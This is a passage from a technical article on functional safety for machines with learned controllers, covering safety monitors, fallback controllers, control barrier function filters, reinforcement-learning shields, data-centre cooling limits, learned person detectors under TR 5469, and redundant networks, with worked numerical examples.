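Both outputs also come from the same end-to-end network in this experiment, so one bad image could plausibly affect both. A simpler objection under IEC 61508 is that a lane detector that can cancel braking is part of the safety function, so somebody has to qualify it. The warehouse robot would have the same problem if the planner could make the safety controller ignore a person by classifying them as behind a barrier.

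### False trips

If a monitor often stops the robot needlessly and somebody has to walk over to restart it each time, staff will soon look for a way to bypass the monitor. Suppose they bypass the protective stop for only 1% of the robot's running time, and six people an hour step into the robot's path. The stop will then be missing 0.06 times an hour when somebody needs it, which is 60,000 times the limit for performance level d. A slightly less sensitive monitor that people leave alone can therefore be much safer.

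Designers still may not move the threshold just to stop complaints. The 2.97 m comes from physics, and a shorter distance would leave some people unprotected. Nesti and colleagues kept the side zones of their rover small because larger ones would have caused many false stops in a corridor two metres wide. They could justify this because the network normally drove at no more than 1 m/s. In the warehouse, the corresponding solution is to drive more slowly near the packing stations, where people would otherwise be in a 3 m field almost all the time.

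Better measurement also helps, but it can involve a compromise. Jäger and colleagues' monitor uses points along the path to estimate how sharply it bends. Noise causes false alarms when the monitor uses few points, but using many smooths out sharp bends in the estimate, so the monitor may miss a real danger.

The monitor can also warn the learned controller before the fallback has to act. Bansal and colleagues tested this in a second simulator, where the monitor alerted the planner to an obstacle it had missed so that it could choose another route. The car completed 29 of 39 runs. In their first simulator, where the learned system could not use such a warning, every run with the obstacle in the lane ended in an emergency stop. If the planner does not respond to the warning, the monitor still stops the car in time, so the safety claim still holds. A warehouse planner could receive a similar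 signal when a person is 4 m away, which would avoid many of the stops at 3 m.

### Machines without an immediate safe state

Cutting the power makes the warehouse robot safe, but a robot that balances on two wheels falls over when its motors stop and could land on someone. In 1995, Sha and colleagues described a separate safety controller for equipment like this that does not fail safely.

The time available to switch to the fallback can be very short. In a simple model of a balancing robot whose mass is 1 m above the wheels, a growing tilt increases by a factor of e (about 2.7) every √(1/9.81) = 0.32 seconds if nothing corrects it. Suppose the fallback controller can recover from tilts of up to 10° and starts acting 0.2 seconds after the monitor detects a problem. The tilt grows by a factor of 1.87 in that time, so the monitor must trigger the switch by about 5.3°, or even earlier if the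 learned controller is pushing the wrong way.

Nesti and colleagues tested this kind of switch on a real inverted pendulum controlled by a small neural network. They calculated the region from which a conventional controller could restore balance and scored each state from 0 at perfect balance to 1 at the edge of the region. The monitor switched to the conventional controller at 1 and back to the network only below 0.1. After a strong push, the network began to lose control, and the conventional controller brought the pendulum back.

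The control loop ran every 4 milliseconds, and the slowest exchange with the network took 3.98 milliseconds. The monitor also switched to the fallback if the network's output arrived late. It checked the present state but did not predict the next one, although Nesti and colleagues acknowledge that a guarantee of stability requires the prediction. They left it out because computing time was short and the estimated region was conservative. The omission never caused a problem in their tests, but a safety assessor would want a stronger justification.

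A fallback that has to keep the robot balancing also needs much more than a brake does, because its power, sensors, computer and motors must all keep working. If the motors and sensors that both controllers share have 5 × 10⁻⁶ dangerous failures per hour, the robot cannot reach performance level d however good the monitor is. The designer would have to duplicate those parts or create a safe state, for instance with spring-loaded legs that drop when the power fails.

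In other processes, the fallback can stop adding to the danger but cannot undo what has already happened. Phan and colleagues simulated an artificial pancreas, a pump that gives insulin to people with diabetes. Too much insulin lowers blood sugar to a dangerous level, and the fallback can only turn the pump off, while the insulin already in the body keeps working. The monitor therefore has to predict whether a dose would make blood sugar fall below the safe range even if the pump were then turned off, and reject such a dose before the patient receives it. The researchers deliberately used a poorly trained network, and the monitor had to step in during 250 of the first 400 runs. They retrained the network as the runs went on, and the monitor did not have to act in the remaining 9,600.

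Chemical reactors behave in a similar way. If the material already inside can heat the reactor by another 12 °C after the feed valve closes, and the vessel is safe up to 200 °C, the valve must close by 188 °C. A plant with a learned controller may also have two fallbacks, an ordinary controller that keeps the process running and an emergency shutdown. If the fallback controller runs in the plant's ordinary control system, IEC 61511 allows it to be credited with reducing risk by a factor of 10 at most, so the shutdown has to provide most of the risk reduction.

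A machine that can usually stop safely may sometimes be unable to. *Physical AI Safety* (Gill-Lakhowal, 2026), an article in the trade magazine Automation World, points out that stopping an action halfway can create risks of its own. If a robot arm freezes while lowering a heavy part over a workbench, the part is left hanging and somebody has to get it down. Gill-Lakhowal recommends that engineers define an approved way out of each action and test it by choosing random moments to withdraw the robot's permission to act. For the arm, the way out might be to finish lowering the part if the bench is clear and to hold it still if somebody is underneath. The monitor then has to check the space below the part as well as the arm.

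## Limiting the learned controller's commands to a safe range

Clause 10.2.3 of TR 5469 describes a supervision function that leaves the learned controller in charge but changes any command outside safe limits, whereas switching to a fallback takes the machine away from the controller altogether. If the controller requests 1.5 m/s when the limit is 0.8 m/s, the robot keeps driving at 0.8 m/s. The Bureau of Indian Standards also calls this design a "safety cage" and says the limits should restrict safe behaviour as little as possible.

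### Fixed limits and limits that depend on the situation

The simplest limit is a constant. If conventional equipment held the warehouse robot to 0.3 m/s everywhere, the robot could always stop within 9 cm, and even a terrible planner could do little harm. But a 100-metre trip would take five and a half minutes instead of just over one, and a better planner could not make the robot drive any faster. The Bureau of Indian Standards warns that simple limits can inhibit a learned component until its behaviour "mimics the limiter itself", which leaves no reason to use it.

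A limit can instead depend on the sensor readings. In the version TR 5469 illustrates, a conventional function works out an acceptable range of outputs for each input and clips the learned controller's output to that range. Suppose the rule limits a robot to 1.5 m/s normally and to 0.5 m/s when anything is within 1 m. This lowers the limit too late, because the robot cannot change speed instantly. It travels 0.3 m before the brakes take hold and another 0.67 m while slowing down, so it is 3 cm from the object when it reaches 0.5 m/s.

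For this reason, the Bureau of Indian Standards considers such limits usually unsuitable for machines whose state lags behind their commands. Engineers have to derive the limits for these machines from how quickly a command can change their speed, position or temperature.

### Invariant sets and control barrier functions

In the Bosch paper *Tunable Real-Time Safety Filters via Set-Based Control Barrier Functions*, Wabersich, Berkel and colleagues (2025) call a set of states control invariant if, from every state in it, at least one permitted command keeps the machine in the set. For a robot driving towards a wall, the state consists of its distance and its speed. The states from which the robot can still stop in time form a control invariant set, which is also the recoverable region for a fallback that brakes. The set of all states in which the robot is not touching the wall is not control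 invariant, because no command can prevent a collision if the robot is 10 cm away at full speed.

A control barrier function *h* measures how far the machine is from the edge of such a set. It is positive inside, zero at the edge and negative outside. For every state in the set, there must also be an available command that satisfies

d*h*/d*t* ≥ −α(*h*),

where α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. Far from the edge, *h* may fall quickly. The closer it gets to zero, the more slowly it may fall, and at zero it may not fall at all, so the machine never crosses the edge.

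The supervision function, often called a safety filter, then chooses the command *u* that is closest to the requested command *u*_req:

minimise ‖*u* − *u*_req‖² subject to d*h*/d*t* ≥ −α(*h*).

If the request already meets the condition, the filter passes it unchanged. *Grasp Execution Without a Planner* (2026), which uses such a filter for robot arms, notes that the filter solves a quadratic program, a standard type of optimisation problem that computers solve quickly, and that it can include several barriers at once. The calculation does not depend on how the request was produced, so the request can come from a neural network that nobody understands.

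Suppose the warehouse robot is driving straight towards a fixed obstacle at distance *d* and must stay at least 0.5 m away. The barrier function is *h* = *d* − 0.5. The distance shrinks at the robot's speed *v*, so d*h*/d*t* = −*v*. With α(*h*) = *g*·*h* and *g* = 1 per second, the condition becomes

*v* ≤ *g*·*h*.

At 3 m from the obstacle, the speed limit is 2.5 m/s, so the filter passes a request for 1.5 m/s unchanged. It starts reducing that request at 2.0 m, and at 1.3 m it allows only 0.8 m/s. If the planner keeps requesting 1.5 m/s, then three seconds after passing the 2.0 m mark the robot is 57 cm from the obstacle and still moving slowly forward.

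### What the guarantee depends on

The example assumes the filter can set the robot's speed freely. But to stay exactly on the limit, the robot has to decelerate at *g*·*v*. At 1.5 m/s, this is 1.5 m/s², the robot's maximum deceleration. Above 1.5 m/s, the robot cannot brake hard enough to follow the limit, and the guarantee fails.

The robot can exceed the limit without hitting the obstacle. At 2 m/s, a robot braking as hard as it can exceeds the limit for two thirds of a second and is back below it 1.5 m from the obstacle. At 4 m/s, the filter starts to act at 4.5 m, but the robot needs 5.3 m to stop even with no reaction time, so it hits the obstacle. The inequality *v* ≤ *g*·*h* does not distinguish between these cases.

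The choice of *g* determines how much braking the filter relies on:

| *g* (per second) | Distance at which a robot at 1.5 m/s starts to slow | Speed limit at 1.3 m | Braking needed at 1.5 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3.5 m | 0.4 m/s | 0.75 m/s² |
| 1 | 2.0 m | 0.8 m/s | 1.5 m/s² |
| 2 | 1.25 m | 1.6 m/s | 3.0 m/s² |

With *g* = 2, the filter restricts the planner less but needs twice the braking that the robot has. With *g* = 0.5, the filter still works on a dusty floor that halves the braking, but the robot slows down 3.5 m before every obstacle.

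The accuracy of the sensors matters just as much. If the scanner overstates every distance by 20 cm, the robot settles 30 cm from the obstacle instead of 50 cm.

The proof also assumes that the obstacle is stationary. If a person walks towards the robot at 1.6 m/s, the distance shrinks at *v* + 1.6, and the condition becomes *v* ≤ *g*·*h* − 1.6. At 1.3 m the limit is −0.8 m/s, so the robot would already have to be reversing.

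A filter that sets speeds also needs motor control that follows them. *Grasp Execution Without a Planner* extends its guarantee to the arm's full dynamics only if the tracking error shrinks quickly enough, and the certified set is then smaller. *Layered Safety* (2026), which tests filters on four-legged and humanoid robots, suggests starting with very cautious settings and adjusting them until the robot performs well enough when the low-level controller is a black box. This is practical for tuning a research robot, but an assessor would probably ask for a proven bound on the tracking error.

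### Predictive filters and shields

A barrier function is easy to find for one robot and one wall, but much harder to find for a machine with many limits that affect each other. A predictive safety filter avoids this problem by searching, at every step, for a sequence of commands that starts with the requested one, respects all the limits and ends in a set of states known to be safe. If no such sequence exists, the filter changes the first command as little as possible to make one exist. Wabersich and colleagues point out that this takes a lot of computing while the machine is running.

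Their own method calculates an invariant set beforehand and turns it into a barrier function. For a machine with a linear model, they let γ be the factor by which the set must grow or shrink for the present state to lie exactly on its edge, and use *h* = 1 − γ. At each step the filter requires

*h*(next) ≥ (1 − *s*)·*h*(now).

With *s* = 1, it only prevents the machine from leaving the set, so it tends to intervene late and abruptly. A smaller *s* makes it intervene earlier and more gently. Computing a suitable set for a simulated chain of five pendulums took about a second, whereas a classical method for finding the largest possible set had not finished after 24 hours.

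Shielding is a related idea from reinforcement learning, where some of the actions a program tries may be dangerous. A shield blocks or changes those actions before they take effect. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an introduction to the field, credits the idea to Alshiekh and colleagues (2018). The shield can sit outside the learning algorithm, as in *Data-Driven Synthesis of Probabilistic Controlled Invariant Sets for Linear MDPs* (2026), so developers can use any algorithm they like.

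*Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) demonstrates this in a simulated grid of tiles, where an agent must reach a goal along a slippery cliff without falling into lava. The software computes the risk of every action in every state and blocks any action whose risk exceeds a threshold, either 1% or 0.1%. Suppose each step carries a 5% chance of slipping one tile towards the lava. The risk is then about 5% on the tile next to the lava, 0.25% on the second tile and 0.0125% on the third. A 1% threshold rules out the nearest tile, and a 0.1% threshold also rules out the second.

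Even the stricter threshold is far from an industrial target. A warehouse robot with a risk of 0.001 per trip and ten trips an hour would have 0.01 dangerous events per hour, 10,000 times the limit for performance level d. The risk calculation also needs the true probability of slipping. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) estimates such probabilities from experience and by default recomputes the shield every 1,000 episodes. A shield with access to the true probabilities serves as the benchmark and is expected to do best.

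A shield can also distort what the controller learns. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* advises that the part of the program that judges actions should learn from the action carried out, not only from the unsafe one proposed. Otherwise it may rate the unsafe action highly because the corrected action had a good result. Phan and colleagues had much the same problem with their pendulum networks.

### Results on real machines

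*Embedding ISO 10218 Safety Compliance in Robots via Control Barrier Functions* (Parma, Tonola and colleagues, 2026) compares two ways of limiting a robot arm's motion during a pick-and-place task while a person moves nearby. The conventional method assumes that the person is always approaching at 1.6 m/s and slows the arm accordingly. The new filter uses the person's measured acceleration to predict how close the arm and the person would come if the arm braked now, and keeps that distance above 25 cm.

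| In 15,000 simulated seconds | Laps completed | Waypoints reached |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional speed limit | 41 | 100% |
| Barrier filter, free to leave the path | 994 | 63% |
| Barrier filter, held close to the path | 789 | 93% |

The command nearest to the request is not always sensible. The version that was free to leave the path avoided the person by swinging the arm far off course and into the operator's workspace. Holding the arm close to its path reduced the number of laps it completed by about a fifth but made its movements much more predictable.

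In Parma and colleagues' test with a real arm and a real person, *h* sometimes became negative while the arm was still moving towards the person, although their paper concludes that the method "mathematically guarantees safety". The person had approached too quickly for the arm to reverse in time, because its acceleration is limited. The arm did brake and then move away, and a larger minimum distance would help. Part of the productivity gain comes from relying on an estimate of the person's acceleration, so the cameras and software that produce the estimate become part of the safety function.

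In several recent experiments, the filter itself is a neural network. *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026) trained one on synthetic warehouse data and used it on a real delivery robot without further training. The robot completed all ten obstacle courses with the filter, while the best planner without a filter completed seven. The barrier value again sometimes fell slightly below zero, possibly because of measurement noise or an inaccurate model, and an extra safety margin around the obstacles prevented a collision. Ten successes in ten runs only show, at 95% confidence, that the robot's failure rate is below about 26%.

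*Distilling Privileged Control Barrier Functions into RGB-Only Safety Filters* (2026) reports that a filter using only camera images reduced a wheeled robot's collisions, based on 180 runs with and without the filter. In *Boundary Sampling to Learn Predictive Safety Filters via Pontryagin's Maximum Principle* (2026), a learned filter corrected a human driver who was trying to race a vehicle around an oval track. The filter slowed the vehicle before the turns, changed the steering by up to 0.6 radians (34°) near the edge, and kept the vehicle on the track when the driver misjudged a turn.

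### Google's data-centre cooling

Google has used limits of this general kind on a large industrial system since at least 2018. From 2016, neural networks recommended cooling settings for its data centres, and operators entered them by hand. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) describes the next version, which controlled the cooling directly. Every five minutes, it took readings from thousands of sensors, predicted how possible actions would affect energy use, and chose the best action that met the operators' safety constraints.

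The learned system, which ran in the cloud, discarded low-confidence actions and those that broke a constraint. The local control system in the data centre then compared the chosen action with its own constraints before carrying it out. If the learned system still violated a constraint, control passed automatically to a neutral state. Operators could also return to the conventional rules at any time, and the handover was gradual to avoid sudden changes in the cooling.

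Google deliberately kept the limits narrower than necessary and accepted smaller savings. Even so, the improvement in cooling efficiency over the old rules grew from 12% to about 30% in nine months. Gamble and Gao planned to widen the limits as the technology matured.

*Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes the successor, whose limits were harder to handle. The learned controller had to obey 59 constraints on its actions and 24 on the resulting measurements, such as water temperatures. In three-month tests at a university and a mixed-use building, run with the building-technology company Trane, it alternated daily with Trane's conventional controller and used 9% less energy at one site and 13% less at the other.

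The action constraints were easy to enforce because the program could discard any setting outside the permitted range. The constraints on measurements depended on predictions by neural networks, and Luo and colleagues acknowledge that nobody could guarantee these constraints would be met. The controller also retrained itself every day, which TR 5469 would allow only at level D.

Sometimes the constraints contradicted each other and left no permitted action. Control then went back to the conventional rules until somebody at Trane switched the learned controller on again. In other cases, the conventional controller took actions that the constraints prohibited for the learned one. The facility managers had never had to write down their constraints so exactly before, and it took a lot of work with Trane to find out which ones were necessary.

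A controller that saves energy by running right at a limit uses up the whole measured margin, so a sensor error can put the true value past the limit. For example, the controller had to keep the water in a shared pipe at or below 45 °F (7.2 °C), and the sensor in that pipe read 2 °F lower than the one in the chiller. The controller learned to set the chiller to 47 °F, which met the limit according to the pipe sensor. If that sensor was the faulty one, the water was 2 °F too warm and every check still passed.

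The 2016 system is well known, but evidence of wider use is limited. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) counts the Trane tests as two field experiments, not a broad and lasting rollout. *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026) cites savings of 14 to 21% from a learned controller in a working data centre in 2025. According to Uptime Institute's *AI cooling optimization* (2026), Google's original figure of up to 40% is still the best-known benchmark, but published savings are not always comparable and may be a poor guide to what operators can expect at their own sites. None of these figures measures safety, and neither Gamble and Gao nor Luo and colleagues claim an integrity level for their constraint checks.

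### When the limits are too tight

These cases partly support the warning in TR 5469 about mimicking the limiter. Parma and colleagues' conventional speed limit held the arm to 15% of its planned speed on average, so a better plan would have made little difference. Google's controller, however, saved a lot of energy within deliberately narrow limits because they still left room for improvement. How much a limit reduces performance therefore depends on whether the best actions lie near it.

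Designers can measure the interference by recording how much the filter changes each command. In simulations for *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* (2025), a robot's learned controller was safe in 41% of runs without a filter. The best barrier filter kept the robot safe with corrections that were on average 45% smaller than those of a comparison filter. A better model or better sensors can often give the planner more freedom in this way. Raising *g* beyond what the brakes can deliver also gives it more freedom, but the guarantee then no longer holds.

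The learned controller may come to rely on the filter, as it may on the protective stop. If the planner always requests 1.5 m/s, the filter alone sets the speed whenever the robot is within 2 m of an obstacle ahead. The filter then works almost continuously, and if it fails while the robot is near the packing stations, somebody could be in danger within seconds.

### What integrity the filter can claim

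The limit in the robot example needs only one line of code, which takes the smaller of the planner's request and *g*·(*d* − 0.5). Engineers can specify this line, review it, test it on both sides of the 2.0 m threshold and probably prove it correct. *Formal Verification of PLCs as a Service* (Lopez-Miguel, Fernández Adiego and colleagues, 2025) describes how specialists at CERN verified programs for industrial controllers in a safety-critical installation at the GSI particle accelerator. *Safe-ROS* (2025) describes similar work on a mobile robot that inspects nuclear sites, where a verified function stops the robot when it gets too close to an obstacle. Systematic capability SC 2, which performance level d would normally require, seems realistic for software this simple.

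Software that solves an optimisation problem in every cycle is harder to qualify. Parma and colleagues' solver missed its 2-millisecond deadline in 0.0004% of cycles, or about seven times an hour at 500 cycles a second. When it did, the arm repeated its previous command. This is probably harmless for 2 milliseconds, but someone would have to show that the misses never come in long runs. The solver was also written in Python and ran on a desktop processor, and an assessor would not readily accept either.

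Wabersich and colleagues avoided this problem on a real electric motor by solving the optimisation for every possible case in advance. This produced a list of 127 regions, each with its own simple formula, so the controller only has to find the right region and apply its formula. This takes at most 28 microseconds of a 150-microsecond cycle. An engineer could check all 127 formulas, but the motor model has only two state variables, and such lists usually grow very quickly as state variables are added.

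One proposal for larger problems is to replace the exact barrier function with a neural network. The machine is then guaranteed only to end up close to the safe set, not to stay inside it. In a simulated vehicle, the network version took 5.47 milliseconds per step and the exact one 5.95, so the network saved little time, although its running time is easier to predict. The learned filters for the delivery and wheeled robots have a more basic problem, because qualifying them would be about as difficult as qualifying the person detector.

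Even a perfect filter would not count in the safety argument if it ran on the warehouse planner's computer, because that computer is not built for safety functions. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (Ding, Cui and colleagues, 2026) claims no integrity level for the software that receives stop commands on its robot, for the same reason. The paper also leaves a program that stops the robot near obstacles out of its safety argument, because nobody had established the program's performance level or its independence.

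The motor electronics are a further obstacle because the filter, unlike the protective stop, relies on them to reduce the speed by the right amount. Their failures therefore count towards the filter's performance level too.

A designer can get around this by running the filter as ordinary software and having the safety controller check the same inequality with its own sensors. If the robot exceeds the limit by more than a small tolerance, the safety controller cuts the power. A robot at 1.5 m/s reaches the limit 2.0 m from a fixed obstacle and needs 1.05 m to stop, so if the filter fails, the robot stops almost a metre short of the obstacle. The safety controller must still use the longer distance of 2.97 m for people approaching the robot. The filter then makes the ride smoother and reduces the number of stops, and the manufacturer can use a learned filter if it does this better.

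## When the learned component must be inside the safety function

Keeping a learned controller outside the safety function works only if a conventional sensor can recognise the hazard. The warehouse robot's scanner can, because any solid object in its protective field can be treated as a hazard. Other machines have to respond differently to people and objects, which a laser scanner cannot tell apart. Their manufacturers can put a neural network inside the safety function, reduce the risk in some other way, or accept a machine that keeps stopping.

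### The case for a learned safety function

An excavator's bucket works within centimetres of soil, so a distance sensor that stopped the machine for every nearby object would prevent it from digging. The sensor must distinguish workers from other objects. The DGUV (2026) test principle, which took effect on 1 February, therefore defines a person detection system as visual object recognition that distinguishes persons from objects by their shape.

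Factories have a milder version of the problem. Brno Region describes a camera with a built-in neural network that watches a production line. The line need not stop when a forklift collects material, but a driver who gets off and walks up to the line may be in danger.

Needless stops reduce output and tempt people to defeat the protection. Technický týdeník, a Czech engineering newspaper, describes technicians who unscrew one half of a safety gate's lock and fix it permanently to the other half. The machine then runs as if the gate were shut, even with people inside. According to the same article, laser barriers stop machines for a passing cart or a drop of water. The article promotes a camera that competes with fences and laser barriers, but this point is easy to believe.

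The best argument for including a learned component is that staff sometimes bypass certified protective stops. If a stop is needed six times an hour and staff bypass it for 1% of the running time, it is unavailable when needed 0.06 times an hour. At the same demand rate, a person detector that misses one person in 10,000 fails 0.0006 times an hour. That is far too often for performance level d, but a hundred times less often than the bypassed stop, provided nobody bypasses the detector.

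Researchers also make the case on productivity grounds. Kurzidem, Matic-Flierl and colleagues (2026) argue in *Dependable Person Detection using AI in Industrial Environments* that conventional safety measures often restrict autonomous machines too much. Fraunhofer IKS's *PROTECT* describes a prototype camera system meant to improve on light barriers by distinguishing people from other objects.

### The case against

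EHS Today's article accepts that AI can make warehouses more efficient, but rules out giving it any responsibility for safety. That position is hard to defend if the alternative is a stop that people bypass. A manufacturer could feasibly collect the 30,000 or so encounters needed to show a miss rate of one in 10,000. But the manufacturer doesn't have to choose between a learned detector and a bypassed stop. Driving more slowly near the packing stations would remove many of the needless stops, and with them the reason for bypassing. Staff can also bypass a camera if it raises too many false alarms.

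Some problems that people cite in favour of AI only require a better conventional sensor. In *Sonair ADAR One 3D ultrasonic sensor is now safety-certified* (Wessling, 2026), Knut Sandven, head of the Norwegian company Sonair, describes the limits of laser scanners. A scanner covers one horizontal slice, usually at leg height, and misses a person leaning in or an overhanging shelf, so robot builders compensate with large margins and low speeds. Sonair's sensor measures distances in three dimensions with ultrasound, and would also detect the chest-height pipe that the warehouse robot's scanner misses.

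The excavator is a harder case, because even a perfect distance sensor cannot tell a worker from a heap of soil. But an excavator usually has a driver, and a network that warns the driver can prevent accidents without anybody relying on it in the risk calculation. The need for a learned safety function is clearest when a machine has no driver and works among both people and harmless objects, as a harvester might in tall crops. Even there, a farmer could fence the field or keep people out while the machine works.

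Fraunhofer IKS, which supports learned detection, writes in a white paper on person detection that technical and legislative challenges still keep AI out of safety-critical environments.

### The three-stage method and a depth network

A manufacturer who includes a network needs a safety argument for it. Clause 7 of TR 5469 divides the work into three stages: acquiring data, extracting knowledge from it (including training), and processing new inputs into outputs. For each stage, engineers choose the properties the component must have. They break each property into topics, look for methods that deal with those topics, and set acceptance criteria, such as a limit on the estimated uncertainty. They then have to show, in an overall argument, that the criteria agree with a general principle of acceptable risk, such as keeping risk as low as reasonably practicable.

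An annex to TR 5469 applies the method to a robot that carries materials around a warehouse. The robot's safety functions are an emergency stop, a protective stop, a speed limit and muting, and only the protective stop uses machine learning. A neural network turns images from cameras around the robot into a depth image, in which each pixel holds a distance. Conventional software converts this into a 3D view, checks it for a safety violation and, if it finds one, sends a stop signal to the motor.

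The network in this design is much easier to specify than a person detector, because a tester can measure the true distance at every pixel with a laser and nobody has to define what a person looks like. The Bureau of Indian Standards edition puts only the network and its depth image at usage level A1 and leaves everything else to existing standards. It then lists six properties.

| Property | Question about the depth network | Stages |
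|---|---|---|
| Specifiability | What must it do, and which training images does it need? | All three |
| Domain shift | What if the warehouse differs from the training images? | Knowledge, output |
| Verifiability | How can engineers assess its performance? | Knowledge, output |
| Robustness | How do ageing, surroundings or hardware changes affect it? | Data, output |
| Interpretability | Are its results understandable and as expected? | Knowledge, output |
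| Transparency | Is there a reason for each design choice? | Knowledge |

These make twelve combinations of property and stage. The annex works through one of them, verifiability at the output stage. Engineers have to define what a correct depth image is and which inputs they will evaluate. They measure performance for pixels, images, sequences and the whole data set, and trace each requirement from a sensor standard to the network. They also have to consider combinations of factors, because a network might work in dim light or on a shiny floor but fail when the two occur together. Finally, they decide beforehand when they will have tested enough.

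The Bureau of Indian Standards concludes that the network is class II because the same analysis identifies methods for the other properties. This seems generous, since the example specifies neither a permitted error nor an amount of test data. Several of its criteria are documents, such as test plans, so an assessor knows what to ask for but not what would be good enough. A second example, a camera network that detects pedestrians for a car, is also class II. It is more concrete about labelling, with two people annotating each image independently and a third annotating a random 10% of the data.

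The depth network also lacks the main benefit of learned perception, because it measures distance without recognising people. The robot therefore still stops for an empty box. The network's advantage over the scanner is that it detects objects above and below a single plane, but an ultrasonic sensor can do that without training.

### Two standards for sensors that protect people

TR 5469 refers the developers of the depth network to IEC 61496 and IEC TS 62998-1. IEC 61496 covers electro-sensitive protective equipment, which detects people without contact. According to Sandven, the standard is written around optical devices such as light curtains and laser scanners, and it uses physical test pieces of a given diameter to define what they must detect.

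A test piece works for a scanner because a cylinder as wide as a leg reflects the laser much as a leg does. The same test proves much less about a neural network. A person detector might ignore the cylinder because it is not a person, and a network that detects the cylinder every time might still miss a worker in a dark coat.

IEC TS 62998-1, a technical specification from 2019, applies to any sensor technology. It pays particular attention to how dependably a sensor detects people under its operating conditions, and it sorts sensors into performance classes. BSI's text links these classes to the existing SILs and performance levels, but deliberately not to the device types in IEC 61496, to prevent misuse. Manufacturers can still use both standards for one product, as with a Leuze safety radar whose certificate lists SIL 2, performance level d, type 3 and performance class D. iTeh Standards'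 *Varnost strojev* (2026) contains a draft that would turn the specification into a full standard.

For class D, Morikawa and Matsubara give a minimum probability of correct output of 1 − 2.5 × 10⁻⁷, or at most one dangerous error in four million outputs. This matches performance level d at four demands an hour. The warehouse robot has six demands an hour, so to meet the same level it may make at most one dangerous error in six million.

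Morikawa and Matsubara show how to apply this to a network that measures distance, using a normal distribution for its outputs. If the depth network's errors had a standard deviation of 5 cm, about one measurement in six million would overstate the distance by more than 25.5 cm, so making the protective field 26 cm longer would be enough.

The weak point is the assumption that rare errors follow a normal distribution. If the network misses a crouching worker and outputs the distance to the wall two metres behind, the error is 40 standard deviations. Under a normal distribution, an error that large is practically impossible, but it is probably the most likely reason for the robot to hit somebody. Engineers therefore have to measure how often such errors occur, which again requires millions of test encounters.

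### Five safety concepts compared

Morikawa and Matsubara compare five ways to reconcile a learned component with the functional safety standards. They score each from 0 (none) to 3 (significant or difficult) on four criteria, so a lower total is better.

| Concept | Development work | Hardware cost | Difficulty | Work after retraining | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety monitor | 2 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 7 |
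| Redundant learned components | 3 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 11 |
| Assessed development process | 2 | 0 | 3 | 2 | 7 |
| Measured failure rate | 1 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 5 |
| Proven in use | 1 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 5 |

Only the safety monitor keeps the learned component outside the safety function. Morikawa and Matsubara consider it the most practical option, despite the cost of extra hardware.

The assessed development process is meant to supply the missing development evidence. Morikawa and Matsubara rated how well techniques for explaining AI models cover four activities: specifying requirements, checking the implementation against them, testing the model's internals and managing quality. The techniques included LIME, which explains individual outputs, and CORELS, which learns a list of readable rules. None fully covered any of the four activities. A learning process adapted from Automotive SPICE, a process standard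 for car software, fully covered only quality management. Good records of a network's training are useful, but they do not make up for a missing specification.

Morikawa and Matsubara nevertheless favour combining these explanation techniques with a measured failure rate, as a practical way to cut development costs. Their scores understate how hard this is. The measured failure rate gets only 2 for difficulty and 1 for development work, although a test for performance level d could take years. The scores also count a point of hardware cost the same as a point of difficulty, even when the hardware is a second computer that a manufacturer can buy and the difficulty is that no method exists.

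### Redundant networks

Redundancy has the worst score in the table, but many engineers would try it first because it works so well for hardware. ISO 26262 treats three or more independent hardware faults occurring together as safe because they are so unlikely. Morikawa and Matsubara suggest that simultaneous wrong outputs from three learned components could be treated the same way, if the components are independent.

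Clause 10.2.4 of TR 5469 lists several kinds of redundancy. A computer can repeat the same calculation and vote on the results, which catches a temporary hardware fault but not a mistake in the network. Developers can also compare measurements with a mathematical model of the machine, or train several networks independently. The Bureau of Indian Standards describes independently trained models as unlikely to fail on the same test cases. To reduce the chance of shared failures, it recommends using different teams, labelling rules, training data, sensors and types of AI.

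John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested the same assumption for ordinary software in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (1986). Working separately, students at two American universities wrote 27 programs from the same specification. Each program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. After every program had passed an acceptance test of 200 cases, Knight and Leveson ran all 27 on a million random inputs.

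Six of the programs never failed, and the worst failed on fewer than 1% of the inputs. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, when independent failures would have caused this on only about 126. On two of those inputs, eight programs failed. The programmers had not copied from each other, but some inputs were harder to handle correctly, and different people made mistakes on them, sometimes the same mistake.

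Redundancy still helped a great deal. An average program failed about 700 times in the million tests, whereas an average pair failed together about 13 times. But that is over 30 times more than the 0.4 or so joint failures expected under the usual assumption of independent failures.

The same arithmetic applies to two person detectors, either of which can stop the robot. Suppose each misses a person with probability *p* and a share β of these misses is common to both. The probability that both miss the person is then

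β*p* + ((1 − β)*p*)².

With *p* = 0.01, the results are as follows.

| Share of failures in common | Both detectors miss the person |
|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 0.0001 |
| 2% | 0.0003 |
| 5% | 0.0006 |
| 20% | 0.0021 |
| 100% (identical copies) | 0.01 |

If a fifth of the failures are common to both networks, the pair fails about 20 times as often as it would if the failures were independent. The share for two networks is hard to know. In Knight and Leveson's experiment it averaged about 2%, and the certificate for Leuze's radar uses 5% for undetected hardware failures and 2% for detected ones. Two image networks could easily share more, because a worker crouching behind a pallet in poor light is hard for any image network to detect.

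Shared failures also limit what better networks can achieve. Two independent detectors could each miss one person in about 2,450 and still meet a joint target of at most one miss in six million. If they share a fifth of their failures, each may miss only one in 1.2 million, which is nearly as hard to demonstrate as the original target. TR 5469 suggests using simulation to show that redundant networks have no common failures, but a simulator without crouching workers would not reveal that both networks miss them.

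The voting rule affects needless stops more than missed people. Suppose each network misses 1% of people and reports a person in 1% of empty scenes, and a fifth of each network's errors occur in every network at once. If either of two networks can stop the robot, they miss 0.21% of people and stop for 1.8% of empty scenes. If two out of three networks must agree, they miss 0.22% of people and stop for 0.22% of empty scenes.

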